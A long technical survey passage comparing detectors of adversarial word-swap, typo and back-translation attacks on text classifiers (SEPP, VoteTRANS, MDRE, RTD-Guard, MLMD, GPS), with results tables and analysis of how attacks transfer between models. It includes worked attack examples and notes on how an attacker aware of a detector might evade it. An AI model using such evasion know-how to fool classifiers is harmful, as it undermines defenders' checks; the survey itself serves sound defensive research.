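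The unedited Spielberg review has gaps of 0.46 to 0.53 and a count of 4, so it looks just like an attack on these features. This is useful for correcting labels, because SEPP also repairs the CNN's ordinary mistakes, but it is a false alarm when the goal is to detect attacks. The CNN mislabeled 11.1% of clean IMDB reviews and RoBERTa-large mislabeled 3.5%, so on at least 7.6% of clean reviews the CNN is wrong and RoBERTa-large gives the opposite label.

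### Detection when the attack stops repeating itself

Nguyen-Son and colleagues report that SEPP distinguishes PWWS texts from their originals with 96.3% accuracy when the victim is the CNN on IMDB. The test set pairs attacked texts with originals that the CNN had labeled correctly, so its clean half excludes reviews the CNN misclassified, like the Spielberg one. Eleven human raters judged 50 pairs of texts and were right 62.1% of the time.

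SEPP also trains on attacked texts. The training set for this test contained 26,531 texts, about half of them generated by PWWS. In another test, the attacked training texts targeted the BiLSTM and the attacked test texts targeted the CNN. SEPP's corrected labels were right for 90.9% of the attacked test set, compared with 94.0% when both sets targeted the same model. PWWS generated the attacked texts in both cases, and the paper reports no test in which SEPP is trained on one attack and tested on another.

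The main competitors were BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet models trained to recognise attacked texts from the text itself. They reached 93 to 95% on the same test, but mostly by memorising the replacements PWWS often makes. The average replacement in a validation text also appeared in about 1,500 training texts. Nguyen-Son and colleagues therefore generated a second set in which PWWS could not reuse earlier replacements. The table gives accuracy with the CNN as the victim model. Soft voting averages the classifiers' probabilities, and hard voting takes the most common label.

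| Detector | IMDB, repeats allowed | IMDB, no repeats | AG-News, repeats allowed | AG-News, no repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large reading the text | 92.7 | 50.9 | 89.3 | 56.5 |
| RoBERTa-large reading the text | 95.0 | 50.0 | 88.4 | 52.4 |
| XLNet-large reading the text | 94.6 | 50.0 | 91.0 | 50.0 |
| Soft voting | 94.6 | 89.1 | 94.8 | 91.9 |
| Hard voting | 94.8 | 89.1 | 92.9 | 94.4 |
| SEPP | 96.3 | 89.6 | 94.3 | 92.7 |

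The detectors that read the text dropped to near chance. With the BiLSTM as the victim they did slightly better, at 64% at most, while SEPP and the two kinds of voting scored between 89 and 97%. This is good evidence that comparing classifiers depends less on the attacker's vocabulary than reading the text does. The results probably exaggerate the difference, though, because the new IMDB training set contained only 1,682 texts, about a sixteenth of the earlier number, and a network with five inputs can learn from so few examples more easily than a large language model can.

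Voting did almost as well as SEPP, except on AG-News without repeats, where it did better. The paper doesn't explain how votes are used to detect attacks. Detectors at chance level could not jointly reach 89%, so presumably the sentiment and topic classifiers vote on a label, and a text is flagged when that label differs from the victim's. If so, a defender can get most of the benefit by comparing labels, without training on attacked texts.

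### When the attack fools the other classifiers too

The results are much worse for attacks on BERT with the short sentences of SST-2. This ensemble consisted of a CNN, an LSTM, BERT and three BERT variants (DistilBERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT). The table shows the percentage of final labels that were correct.

| Method | Clean | DeepWordBug | TextBugger | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 88.6 | 10.2 | 14.8 | 2.3 |
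| Adversarial training | 88.6 | 45.5 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| Hard voting | 89.8 | 40.9 | 60.2 | 43.2 |
| Soft voting | 87.5 | 54.6 | 69.3 | 58.0 |
| SEPP | 89.8 | 55.7 | 72.7 | 63.4 |

TextFooler queried only BERT, yet it cut the accuracy of hard voting from 89.8% to 43.2%, so at least half of the ensemble misclassified most of its texts. SEPP's accuracy under the same attack was 63.4%. The new label may be correct for some of these texts, and no choice of reference models would help with those. Human readers in Yin and colleagues' study often gave attacked SST-2 sentences the opposite of their original label.

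SEPP's lead over soft voting comes from very few texts. The test set appears to contain 88 texts, since 17 of the 20 figures in the table are multiples of 1/88 after rounding, and 88 is about a tenth of SST-2's public validation set, the share the paper sets aside for testing. If so, SEPP leads soft voting by one text on DeepWordBug, three on TextBugger and about five on TextFooler. Hard voting's drop from 79 correct labels to 38 is far too large to be explained by sampling chance.

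### Disagreement, or just a better second model?

In most of SEPP's tests, the victim is a small network and three of the other classifiers are large pre-trained models. Nguyen-Son and colleagues also combined the CNN with one other classifier at a time, which helps show where the gain comes from. "Attacked" here means the test set after PWWS has edited the texts whose predicted labels it could flip.

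| Classifiers | IMDB, clean | IMDB, attacked | AG-News, clean | AG-News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN alone | 88.9 | 22.9 | 91.7 | 62.6 |
| CNN + BiLSTM | 87.3 | 68.0 | 92.2 | 83.0 |
| CNN + BERT-large | 95.2 | 91.9 | 95.9 | 94.5 |
| CNN + XLNet-large | 95.0 | 92.6 | 94.7 | 94.3 |
| CNN + RoBERTa-large | 97.0 | 95.7 | 95.4 | 93.3 |
| All five (SEPP) | 96.6 | 94.0 | 96.5 | 95.7 |

The BiLSTM brings accuracy under attack back to 68.0% on IMDB, and BERT-large brings it to 91.9%. RoBERTa-large alone does more for the CNN than all four partners together, at least on IMDB. (The row for XLNet needs some caution. Its four figures are identical to those that the paper gives for soft voting over all five classifiers, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.)

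Suppose a defender has a victim and one reference model, and uses the reference's label whenever the two disagree. When they agree, their shared label is also the reference's, so the output is always the reference's label. This is why a strong partner matters so much. A combination can be more accurate than the reference only if it has a way to identify inputs on which to use the victim's label instead.

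SEPP's pairs seem to behave roughly this way. The CNN paired with the BiLSTM scores 87.3% on clean reviews, close to the BiLSTM's own 87.0% and below the CNN's 88.9%. The CNN paired with RoBERTa-large scores 97.0%, while RoBERTa-large alone scores 96.5%. So a defender who can run RoBERTa-large on every text, as SEPP requires, could use it to assign the labels and avoid four model runs.

But strength isn't the whole explanation. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations* (Liu, Dras and Zhang, 2022) attacked a BERT model on IMDB and measured how often other models labeled the attacked reviews correctly. The attacks were random typing errors, a version of Genetic, and back-translation, in which software translates a review into another language and back. BART is another pre-trained language model.

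| Second model | Clean | Typing errors | Word swaps | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained again with another random seed | 92.9 | 36.6 | 70.0 | 18.3 |
| XLNet | 93.4 | 57.7 | 79.2 | 32.9 |
| BART | 94.3 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 30.1 |
| RoBERTa | 95.3 | 86.1 | 87.1 | 32.2 |

XLNet is hardly more accurate than BERT on clean reviews, but it correctly classifies 79% of the word-swap attacks, compared with 70% for the retrained BERT. A reference model can therefore help by being different, even if it is not much more accurate. The retrained BERT's success on most of the attacks suggests that many of them exploit chance features of one training run.

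Simply deploying the stronger model makes the most sense when the victim is a small network that the defender owns and can replace. A separate comparison still makes sense if the victim belongs to someone else, if the operator wants to know who is attacking as well as get the label right, or if the victim is already the best model available. This last condition roughly held on SST-2, where the references helped least, although the short sentences may also have contributed.

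Replacing the CNN with RoBERTa doesn't solve the problem either, because attackers would then query RoBERTa. In Mozes and colleagues' tests, PWWS fooled RoBERTa on more than half of the IMDB reviews. The 95.7% for the CNN with RoBERTa-large comes from attacks that did not use RoBERTa's outputs.

### Two models that are wrong to different degrees

A comparison of labels fails when both models make the same mistake. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation* that this happens often. TextBugger's attacks on a CNN also fooled an LSTM for 54% of news headlines, 55% of short film reviews and 31% of IMDB reviews. The LSTM would have mislabeled some of these texts without any attack, since it mislabels 13 to 22% of clean texts, depending on the dataset.

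Their remedy is to compare how confident the two models are. If the first model gives the labels probabilities p₁, p₂, … and the second gives q₁, q₂, …, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

D = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

D is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The detector passes a text only if the models agree on the label and D is below a threshold ε.

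In the paper's example, a critic calls a film "an appealingly juvenile trifle that delivers its share of laughs and smiles". Back-translation turns this into "a delightful childish trifle that can bring laughter and a smile". Both models now label the sentence negative, the CNN with a probability of 0.966 and the LSTM with 0.681. The divergence is

0.966 × ln(0.966 / 0.681) + 0.034 × ln(0.034 / 0.319) ≈ 0.26

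which is above the threshold of 0.111, so the detector flags a text that fooled both models. The flag depends on the LSTM's hesitation. Had the LSTM given the wrong label a probability of about 0.81 or more, D would have fallen below 0.111 and the text would have passed.

Choosing ε requires no attacked texts, because Dong and colleagues searched for the value that best separates unattacked texts a model mislabels from those it labels correctly. This is an advantage over SEPP, but it relies on natural mistakes and attacks producing similar divergences.

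They tested the detector on about 3,600 adversarial texts from TextBugger (limited to synonym swaps), TextFooler and back-translation, with an equal number of clean texts. Comparing labels alone caught 60% of attacks on the CNN, and adding the divergence raised this to 82%. For attacks on the LSTM, the rate rose from 65% to 83%. For back-translation, which label comparison caught least often, it rose from 52–54% to 76–77%.

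The paper reports a "false positive rate" of 26% for the CNN, but it defines this as the share of flagged texts that are clean. The usual false positive rate, the share of clean texts that are flagged, is about 29%, compared with 8% for label comparison alone. If one text in a hundred were adversarial, about 7% of the flags from label comparison would be correct, and about 3% with the divergence added. The divergence can flag a clean text even when the two models agree on its label, because they can still differ in confidence. This CNN was probably overconfident, as it had reached 100% accuracy on its IMDB training texts.

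Detection runs each model once, which takes about 10 milliseconds per text. Since so many flags are false, Dong and colleagues try to repair flagged texts instead of blocking them. They generate variants, discard any that the detector still flags, and count the labels predicted for the rest until one label has enough statistical support. Back-translated variants repaired 77% of the attacked texts and took about two minutes per text. Synonym swaps chosen to reduce the divergence repaired 54% and took one second.

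The two models have to be chosen carefully. In one test, TextBugger searched for edits that would also lower the divergence between them. On IMDB, it evaded the CNN and LSTM pair for 6.5% of texts, but an LSTM and BiLSTM pair for 43.8%. An LSTM and a BiLSTM work in much the same way, so an edit that changes one's output presumably tends to change the other's.

### VoteTRANS: voting over edited copies

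Largely the same team that built SEPP later tried to avoid training on attacked texts. In *VoteTRANS*, Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues (2023) start from the observation that most attempts in an attacker's search fail, so a successful adversarial text is usually surrounded by near-copies that the victim labels correctly. VoteTRANS makes such copies and asks for their labels:

1. Take a word of the incoming text and replace it in turn with each substitute that a known attack would try, for instance its WordNet synonyms.
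2. Get the victim's label for every copy, and also the labels of any reference models, which the paper calls support models.
3. Find the most common label among the copies. If it differs from the victim's label for the incoming text, or only ties with it, flag the text.
4. Otherwise go on to the next word, starting with the words that matter most to the prediction. If no word raises a flag, the text passes.

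In the paper's example, PWWS changes a news item about a project "to test wireless public transport" to read "to tryout radiocommunication public transport". The CNN then classifies the item as business instead of science and technology. When VoteTRANS replaces "radiocommunication" with "radio" or "wireless", the CNN classifies it correctly again.

Without support models, VoteTRANS is another test of how fragile the prediction is, much like the word-hiding part of ADDMU. Adding one support model means that it also compares the two models' labels. Suppose the support model, RoBERTa, consistently predicts "technology" where the victim, a CNN, predicts "business". Replacing an irrelevant word such as "project" then gives equal numbers of both labels, and VoteTRANS flags the text because a tie is enough. It will therefore also tend to flag clean texts that the victim mislabels.

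The results for PWWS attacks on the CNN with AG-News show the effect. The test set had 250 attacked and 250 clean texts, and the counts below are calculated from the published F1 and TPR.

| Support models | Attacks caught | Clean texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 237 | 11 |
| LSTM | 247 | 18 |
| RoBERTa | 248 | 16 |
| LSTM and RoBERTa | 246 | 9 |
| BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT | 248 | 6 |

Without a support model, VoteTRANS caught 95% of these attacks and raised 11 false alarms, so most of its success here doesn't come from disagreement between models. Adding one support model lets it catch about ten more attacks but adds a few false alarms. With two or three, one model that disagrees with the rest can no longer cause a tie, and false alarms fall below 11.

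Support models help more when the defender takes substitutes from a different attack than the one the attacker used. With substitutes from PSO, another synonym attack, adding RoBERTa as support raised the F1 against PWWS from 88.1% to 96.1%. With substitutes from Checklist, which only changes things like names, places and numbers, the F1 rose from 41.4% to 83.9%. So although VoteTRANS needs no training, it still requires a guess about how the attacker edits. Nguyen-Son and colleagues tested it on character and word edits and left sentence-level rewriting outside its scope.

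VoteTRANS does worse on short texts. On single-sentence film reviews with DistilBERT as the victim, its F1 was 83.8% against PWWS and 79.1% against BAE. The predicted label for one clean sentence, "your children will be occupied for 72 minutes", changed under 29 of 39 single-word edits. The label for its attacked version changed under only one of 42, so the attack had made the prediction more stable. VoteTRANS also did worse when PWWS kept editing until the CNN was at least 90% confident in the wrong topic. Its F1 fell to 79.2%, though only 19 attacked texts reached that confidence.

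The many copies require a lot of computation. With RoBERTa as support, VoteTRANS needed about 216 model predictions per AG-News text and 1,151 per IMDB review, averaged over equal numbers of attacked and clean texts. An attacked review took 0.4 seconds because VoteTRANS usually detected the attack after checking the first few words, while a clean one took 17.5 seconds because it had to check every word. Nearly every text in ordinary traffic is clean, so the average time would be close to 17.5 seconds. Checking only the most important 5% of words reduces the number of predictions per IMDB review to 61 and still gives an F1 of 94.7%.

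### MDRE: distances in four models

Liu and colleagues propose the multi-distance representation ensemble (MDRE) in the study of attacks on BERT. Like RDE, it assumes that an attacked text lies unusually far from the training texts with the same predicted label. MDRE measures this distance in four models and does not compare the models' labels.

MDRE gets the victim model's label for each incoming text, then computes the text's feature vector in BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and BART. In each of the four models, it measures the distance to the nearest training text with that label. A logistic regression converts a weighted sum of the four distances into a probability of attack. Liu and colleagues trained the regression separately for each attack, on thousands of attacked texts and their originals. Detection requires one run of each model and four searches through the training texts.

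The table gives its accuracy, in percent, when half of the texts are adversarial. MultiNLI, like SNLI, consists of sentence pairs. The last column shows the best result from a detector that uses only one of the four models.

| Dataset and attack | MDRE | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, typing errors | 91.9 | 89.5 |
| IMDB, word swaps | 75.6 | 75.4 |
| IMDB, back-translation | 95.1 | 93.3 |
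| MultiNLI, typing errors | 70.2 | 68.5 |
| MultiNLI, word swaps | 63.2 | 63.7 |
| MultiNLI, back-translation | 68.1 | 67.4 |

Using four models instead of one adds at most 2.4 points. The result for word swaps on IMDB is also lower than a much simpler method, comparing RoBERTa's label with the victim's, would probably have achieved. RoBERTa gave the correct label for 87% of those attacked reviews and the victim gave the wrong one, so the comparison would have detected that 87%. If the two models disagreed on about 5% of the clean reviews, the comparison would be about 91% accurate overall. Even if all of RoBERTa's errors on the whole IMDB test set fell among these clean reviews, accuracy would be 87%.

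The result is the opposite for back-translation. RoBERTa, XLNet and BART each gave the same label as the fooled BERT on about two-thirds of the back-translated reviews, so comparing BERT's label with that of any one of them would miss most of these attacks. MDRE, however, detects them with 95% accuracy. Among these detectors, this is the clearest evidence that comparing labels doesn't catch every kind of attack. The frequent agreement may also mean that the translation changed what many of the reviews said.

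MDRE may also have scored highly because it learned to recognise machine-translated prose, since all the attacked texts in this test had gone through translation software and none of the clean ones had. Testing it on back-translated reviews that BERT still labels correctly would show whether this is the case, but Liu and colleagues kept only the translations that changed BERT's prediction. If MDRE flagged the correctly labelled translations as well, it would also flag honest reviews that people wrote in another language and ran through translation software before posting.

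## RTD-Guard: a pre-trained language model as the reference

Comparing labels fails when an attack makes the reference models assign the same wrong label as the victim, as back-translation often did in Liu and colleagues' tests. RTD-Guard avoids this problem by using a reference model that assigns no labels, a language model trained to spot swapped words. RTD-Guard hides the words this model rates most suspicious and checks how much the victim's confidence changes. Zhu and colleagues, a different team from the one behind TREATED, published it in March 2026. They say it requires no prior knowledge of attacks.

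### Learning to spot swapped words

The training task is called replaced-token detection (RTD). Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *ELECTRA*, introduced it as a cheaper way to train language models. Two networks learn together from ordinary English text:

1. The procedure hides about 15% of the tokens, chosen at random.
2. A small language model, the generator, fills each gap with a plausible token.
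3. A larger model, the discriminator, reads the result and estimates for every token the probability that it is a replacement.

Suppose the original text is "the judge read the verdict" and the generator replaces "read" with "wrote". The discriminator should flag only "wrote". Looking for rare words would not help it, because "wrote" is a common word that fits the sentence less well. If the generator happens to produce the original word, that word counts as genuine.

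Training worked best when the generator was a quarter to half the size of the discriminator. Clark and colleagues suspect that a stronger generator makes the task too hard for the discriminator. An attacker with a strong language model might therefore find replacements that it can't spot.

*BFClass* (2021) and *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) had already used ELECTRA's discriminator to look for backdoor triggers, which are words that an attacker plants in training texts to control the classifier later. Zhu and colleagues' claim to be the first to use the discriminator for defense is therefore limited to adversarial examples.

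### From suspicious words to a verdict

RTD-Guard uses the largest ELECTRA discriminator without any further training. It works in four steps.

1. Run the text x through the discriminator to get a replacement probability for each token.
2. Hide the k tokens with the highest probabilities behind a mask symbol, which gives a second text xₘ. The default is k = 5.
3. Query the victim model on both texts. Let c be the label it predicts for x, and f(x)_c its probability for that label.
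4. Compute S = (f(x)_c − f(xₘ)_c)² and flag the text if S is above a threshold τ. The default of 0.09 corresponds to a change in confidence of 0.3.

The following example uses invented numbers and k = 2. An attacker changes "a moving story with a superb cast" to "a moving fable with a resplendent cast".

| Text | Hidden words | Victim's label and confidence | Confidence in that label after hiding | S |
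|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | moving, cast | favourable, 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.004 |
| Attacked | fable, resplendent | unfavourable, 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.303 |

RTD-Guard flags the attacked text and passes the clean one. The clean text passes only because "superb" stayed visible. If that word had been hidden, the victim's confidence might have dropped by more than 0.3, causing a false alarm.

Squaring the difference also makes a rise in confidence count as much as a fall. If hiding five tokens raises the victim's confidence in a clean review from 0.60 to 0.95, S is 0.12 and RTD-Guard flags the review. You wouldn't expect confidence to rise after removing an attacker's edits, so a rule that counts only falls might avoid some false alarms.

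In one of the paper's examples, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in a news item about an email scam. This changed BERT's label from science and technology to world news, with 54% confidence. RTD-Guard hid "hoax", "battalion" and the first part of "leiter" (ELECTRA splits unfamiliar words into pieces). It also hid an unedited "chief" elsewhere in the item. BERT then returned to the right label with 96% confidence.

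### Results against six other detectors

Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard on part of Yoo and colleagues' benchmark, with BERT as the victim, four word-level attacks, and texts from AG-News, IMDB and Yelp. The table gives the AG-News results, with TPRs as percentages at an FPR of 10% and times for 2,444 texts from the TextFooler test. The competing detector WDR deletes each word in turn and trains a classifier on the resulting changes in confidence. GradMask, another competitor, hides the words with the largest gradients, meaning those that most affect the victim's prediction.

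| Detector | What it needs besides the text | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 probability | nothing from the victim | 69.5 | 66.2 | 23.0 | 123.1 |
| Plain Gaussian | internal features | 78.3 | 71.6 | 68.3 | 40.6 |
| FGWS | probabilities, word counts | 82.4 | 91.0 | 65.0 | 78.3 |
| RDE | internal features | 95.8 | 89.7 | 89.6 | 63.9 |
| WDR | attack examples, one query per word | 96.5 | 94.2 | 91.4 | 384.1 |
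| GradMask | gradients | 95.4 | 90.9 | 90.6 | 168.3 |
| RTD-Guard | probabilities from two queries | 97.5 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 35.3 |

RTD-Guard had the highest AUC and F1 on all three datasets, except against TF-adjusted on IMDB, where its AUC was 96.5 and RDE's was 98.0. These are strong results for a detector that needs so little access to the victim. But at an FPR of 10%, most flags would be false alarms if attacks were rare.

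RTD-Guard is also fast, at about 14 milliseconds per text. Adding it to BERT, which took 8.9 seconds alone, makes the process take about four times as long, although the paper calls the increase marginal. RTD-Guard is still far faster than VoteTRANS.

The IMDB results may also somewhat overstate how well RTD-Guard works. The paper lists BERT's accuracy on IMDB as 99.0%, although the larger RoBERTa-large mislabeled 3.5% of IMDB reviews in Nguyen-Son and colleagues' tests. The 99.0% was probably measured on a selected set with few of BERT's own mistakes, which would make false alarms look rarer.

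The tests leave out SST-2, so they don't show how well RTD-Guard works on short texts. Hiding five tokens removes about 3% of a typical IMDB review but almost a third of a typical SST-2 sentence. A defender would probably have to use a smaller k for short texts or accept many more false alarms.

### Which parts of the method matter

RTD-Guard works about as well whichever way it removes the suspicious tokens. On AG-News, masking gave AUCs of 97.5 to 98.4, while deleting the tokens, replacing them with an unknown-word symbol or refilling the gaps gave 96.3 to 98.0. A defender could therefore delete the tokens if the victim model has no mask symbol.

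The size of the discriminator matters more on news than on reviews. The smallest ELECTRA model (14 million parameters) caught 90.9% of BAE attacks on AG-News, while the largest (335 million) caught 98.1%. On IMDB and Yelp, the middle model (110 million) matched or exceeded the largest one's AUC in five of the eight combinations of attack and dataset. The paper's claim that larger models do progressively better on every attack and dataset is therefore too strong.

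Choosing which words to hide by their oddness seems to work better than choosing them by their gradients. GradMask, which uses gradients, raised more false alarms when Zhu and colleagues increased the number of hidden words. Gradients pick out the words that most affect the prediction, and in a clean review these are often the words that express the reviewer's opinion. In clean text, the discriminator tends to pick names, rare terms and connecting words, and a review usually keeps its meaning without them.

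The RTD-Guard experiments don't test hiding random words, which would show how much of the success depends on finding the edited words. Tuck and Verma made this comparison for their detector, GPS, which measures how far a text's feature vector moves when one word is hidden. The vectors of attacked texts moved 1.93 times as far as those of clean texts with words chosen by gradient, and 1.88 times as far with random words. So hiding almost any word seems to have a large effect on an attacked text's vector. But GPS was still more accurate with gradients, averaging 88.5% over all 18 of their tests, compared with 77.5% with random words.

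### Other detectors that hide words

Masked language model-based detection (MLMD), which Zhang and colleagues published in 2023, also uses a language model to check the wording, but it takes more work. It hides each word in turn, uses RoBERTa to generate three words for the gap, and runs the victim model on each resulting text. If many of the labels differ from the original one, MLMD flags the text. The idea is that RoBERTa's replacements bring an attacked text closer to ordinary language, while a clean text is already close to it.

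A text of n words requires 3n queries to the victim, or 129 for a 43-word news item and 645 for a 215-word review. MLMD also needs labelled clean and attacked texts to set its threshold.

The RTD-Guard paper doesn't mention MLMD, but both teams tested WDR, so the two methods can be roughly compared. The table gives F1 scores in percent, with BERT as the victim model.

| Dataset and attack | MLMD | WDR in the MLMD tests | RTD-Guard | WDR in the RTD-Guard tests |
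|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, PWWS | 96.1 | 95.9 | 94.6 | 92.6 |
| AG-News, TextFooler | 98.5 | 97.1 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| IMDB, PWWS | 94.5 | 95.0 | 93.0 | 91.4 |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 94.7 | 94.9 | 94.8 | 94.4 |

MLMD has the higher score in three rows, but WDR also did better in the MLMD tests, so those tests were probably easier. RTD-Guard beats WDR in every row, and MLMD beats it in two. The teams may have trained WDR differently, and the gaps are small. Still, RTD-Guard appears to do about as well as MLMD with a tiny fraction of the queries.

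Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, reduced the computation MLMD needs by hiding only the 30% of words with the largest gradients. F1 fell by at most half a point in 43 of 48 tests. But the defender needs access to the victim model's gradients, a requirement RTD-Guard was designed to avoid.

GPS needs gradients too. Tuck and Verma, who presented it at the AAAI conference in 2026, use them to rank the words by importance. GPS then hides the top 20 one at a time and computes for each:

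sensitivity of word w = 1 − cos(e, e_w)

Here e is the vector of the full text and e_w is the vector with w hidden. A BiLSTM takes the sensitivities and importance scores in word order and classifies the text as adversarial or not. Hiding only five words gave over 98% of the performance reached by hiding 50.

The abstract gives GPS's accuracy as over 85%, which is true on average, but individual results range from 75.5% to 96.8%. BERT-Attack, which takes its replacement words from BERT, was the hardest attack to detect. GPS exceeded 85% on it in only one of six tests, and at least one of two earlier detectors did better in all six. GPS seems to be weaker at detecting replacements that fit their context.

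### What RTD-Guard assumes about the attack

RTD-Guard does not train on adversarial examples, so in that sense it needs no prior knowledge of attacks. But Zhu and colleagues describe an attacker who uses word-level attacks. The method also relies on the attacker's new words looking out of place and on the victim model's prediction being unstable.

RTD-Guard may handle BAE so well because the attack resembles its pre-training. ELECTRA's discriminator learned from swaps that a masked language model proposed, and BAE gets its substitutes from BERT, another masked language model. Similarly, FGWS does best on PWWS because both use WordNet. Good results on BAE therefore don't guarantee good results on swaps that a person or a much stronger language model has chosen.

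Zhu and colleagues did not test RTD-Guard on character-level attacks, because they argue that spell-checkers often filter them easily. This is a weak reason to leave them out, since Zhou and colleagues found that spell-checkers also flag names and slang. ELECTRA would probably rate many misspellings as out of place, but it splits an unfamiliar word into several pieces, so a few typos could use up all five masks. MLMD achieved encouraging F1 scores of 94 to 96% on DeepWordBug and TextBugger when BERT was the victim, but it checks every word.

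A fluent paraphrase may contain no odd word that would reveal the attack. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) trained a detector to estimate how likely a text is to be adversarial (*Distinguishing Non-natural from Natural Adversarial Samples for More Robust Pre-trained Language Model*). In one example, it gave a film review a score of 0.3%, TextFooler's version 98.7%, and a paraphrase 0.4%. The paraphrase had also lost the original's praise, so the victim model's new label was hardly a mistake.

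One example doesn't show that paraphrases are undetectable. Detectors that Wang and colleagues trained on texts from the same paraphrasing program caught 93 to 95% of the paraphrases, with false positive rates of 4 to 13%. These detectors may have learned the program's style, which RTD-Guard can't do. The attacks by Sultana and colleagues, which use language models to rewrite the text, would be a much harder test for RTD-Guard than the four word-level attacks in its paper.

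Word-level attacks can sometimes succeed without obviously odd wording. When Wang and colleagues restricted attacks on BERT to texts that their detector scored below 50%, TextFooler's success rate on IMDB dropped from 86.6% to 40.4%, and BERT-Attack's from 87.5% to 18.9%. These drops suggest that both attacks rely on unnatural wording for much of their success.

RTD-Guard might fail against attacks that push a text far past the decision boundary. The three adversarial texts that Zhu and colleagues print are all fairly close to it, with only 54, 63 and 72% confidence in the wrong label. In the 63% example, an attack changed eleven words in a sports item, and RTD-Guard restored the right label by hiding five of them. Had the attacker continued until BERT was 95% confident, the changed words that RTD-Guard left visible might have been enough to keep the wrong label.

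Confidence in a wrong prediction can also fall further when it starts high, which helped FGWS against stronger attacks. But FGWS has no limit on the number of words it replaces, while RTD-Guard stops at five tokens. The RTD-Guard paper doesn't test Yoo and colleagues' stronger versions of TextFooler and PWWS.

RTD-Guard was tested only with BERT as the victim model, and its performance may also depend on that choice. In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, GradMask, which also measures a change in confidence, had F1 scores of 88 to 97% on BERT and ALBERT but only 73 to 86% on a CNN and an LSTM. They explain that these smaller networks are less confident in their predictions, so hiding a word causes a smaller change. RTD-Guard could have the same problem, although it chooses which words to hide differently.

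Zhu and colleagues stress the limitation that the discriminator has to match the language of the text. ELECTRA was trained on English, so they expect the detector to be unreliable on multilingual input.

### Large language models as defenders

A large language model can consider a whole text rather than score one token at a time. *ExplainableGuard* (2025) has DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model that writes out intermediate reasoning, examine each suspicious text in the role of a security analyst. The operator can then check the reasoning as an explanation. *Large Language Model Sentinel* (2024) instead uses a language model to clean up the input before another language model classifies it. Cleaning can restore the right label without separately deciding whether the text is adversarial. *Defensive Dual Masking for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2026) pursues the same goal more simply, by masking suspicious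 tokens before classification.

Such a model might detect an odd substitution that ELECTRA misses, but a fluent paraphrase may contain nothing odd for either model to detect. The large model could still label the paraphrase itself and compare that label with the victim's. The defender would then be comparing labels again, as in SEPP, and might do better to use the large model as the classifier. Large models can also be fooled, as Guo and colleagues' word-swap attacks on GPT-4o showed, and generating a chain of reasoning for every incoming text takes far more computation than one pass through ELECTRA.

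## Shared mistakes and attackers who know about the detector

A reference model that assigns labels, such as a large language model labeling a suspicious paraphrase, can reveal an attack only if it doesn't make the same mistake as the victim. It may share a weakness with the victim and be fooled by accident, or an attacker who knows about it may fool it on purpose.

### How often attacks transfer between text classifiers

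Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, measured transfer among 63 classifiers. Most were CNNs, LSTMs and BiLSTMs of various depths that read a text as words, characters or both. Others were BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT models. For each model, the team attacked 1,000 texts with PWWS and with a version of Genetic, picked 500 adversarial examples that fooled it, and tested them on the other models. The table shows the percentage of AG-News examples made with PWWS against one model that a second model also mislabeled.

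| Attacked model | LSTM | BiLSTM | CNN | BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8 | 39.4 | 35.3 | 19.0 |
| BiLSTM | 38.7 | 42.0 | 33.7 | 18.3 |
| CNN | 34.3 | 33.4 | 44.2 | 16.9 |
| BERT family | 35.7 | 34.6 | 34.8 | 39.6 |

These rates limit how many attacks a detector can miss by comparing labels. If the victim is a CNN and the only reference is a BERT model, the comparison misses an attack only when BERT gives the same wrong label, which happens for at most 16.9% of these texts. With BERT as the victim and a CNN as the reference, the limit is 34.8%.

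The true miss rates are probably lower, since a fooled reference model may choose a different wrong topic than the victim does. The table also counts texts that the second model would have mislabeled without any attack.

Attacks do not transfer equally well in both directions. BERT models resist attacks made on smaller networks. Yuan and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT models spreading their attention over more words, so that changing a few has less effect. But when the victim is a BERT model, all four kinds of reference fail on 35 to 40% of the attacks. A defender protecting a strong model therefore gains much less from comparing labels, as SEPP's results for BERT on SST-2 also suggest.

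### What raises and lowers transfer

The team first trained each model twice with different random seeds and measured transfer between the two copies. They then changed one feature at a time to find out which differences between models affect transfer. The table shows how much the transfer rate after each change differed from the rate between copies, in percentage points.

| What differs between the models | PWWS, AG-News | PWWS, film reviews | Genetic, AG-News | Genetic, film reviews |
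|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization (words, pieces of words or characters) | 28.6 | 28.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 14.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Word vectors | 8.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Tokenization has the most effect on whether models share mistakes. PWWS attacks on models that use GloVe vectors fooled other GloVe models 50% of the time but character-based models only 22%. A defender who wants a low q should therefore pick references that tokenize the text differently from the victim. TREATED can't do this, because splitting the victim's embedding layer doesn't change the tokens.

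Such differences don't always help. Changing the tokenization reduced transfer by at most 5 points in the Genetic columns, compared with almost 29 for PWWS. The protection from a diverse set of references therefore depends on the attack, even though comparing labels seems to assume nothing about it.

Some edits fool nearly every model. In one news item about a Senate committee's vote on NASA's budget, changing "cut" to "contract" fooled all 63 models. Because the item concerns both politics and space, it probably falls between two topic categories, which may have made its label unusually easy to change.

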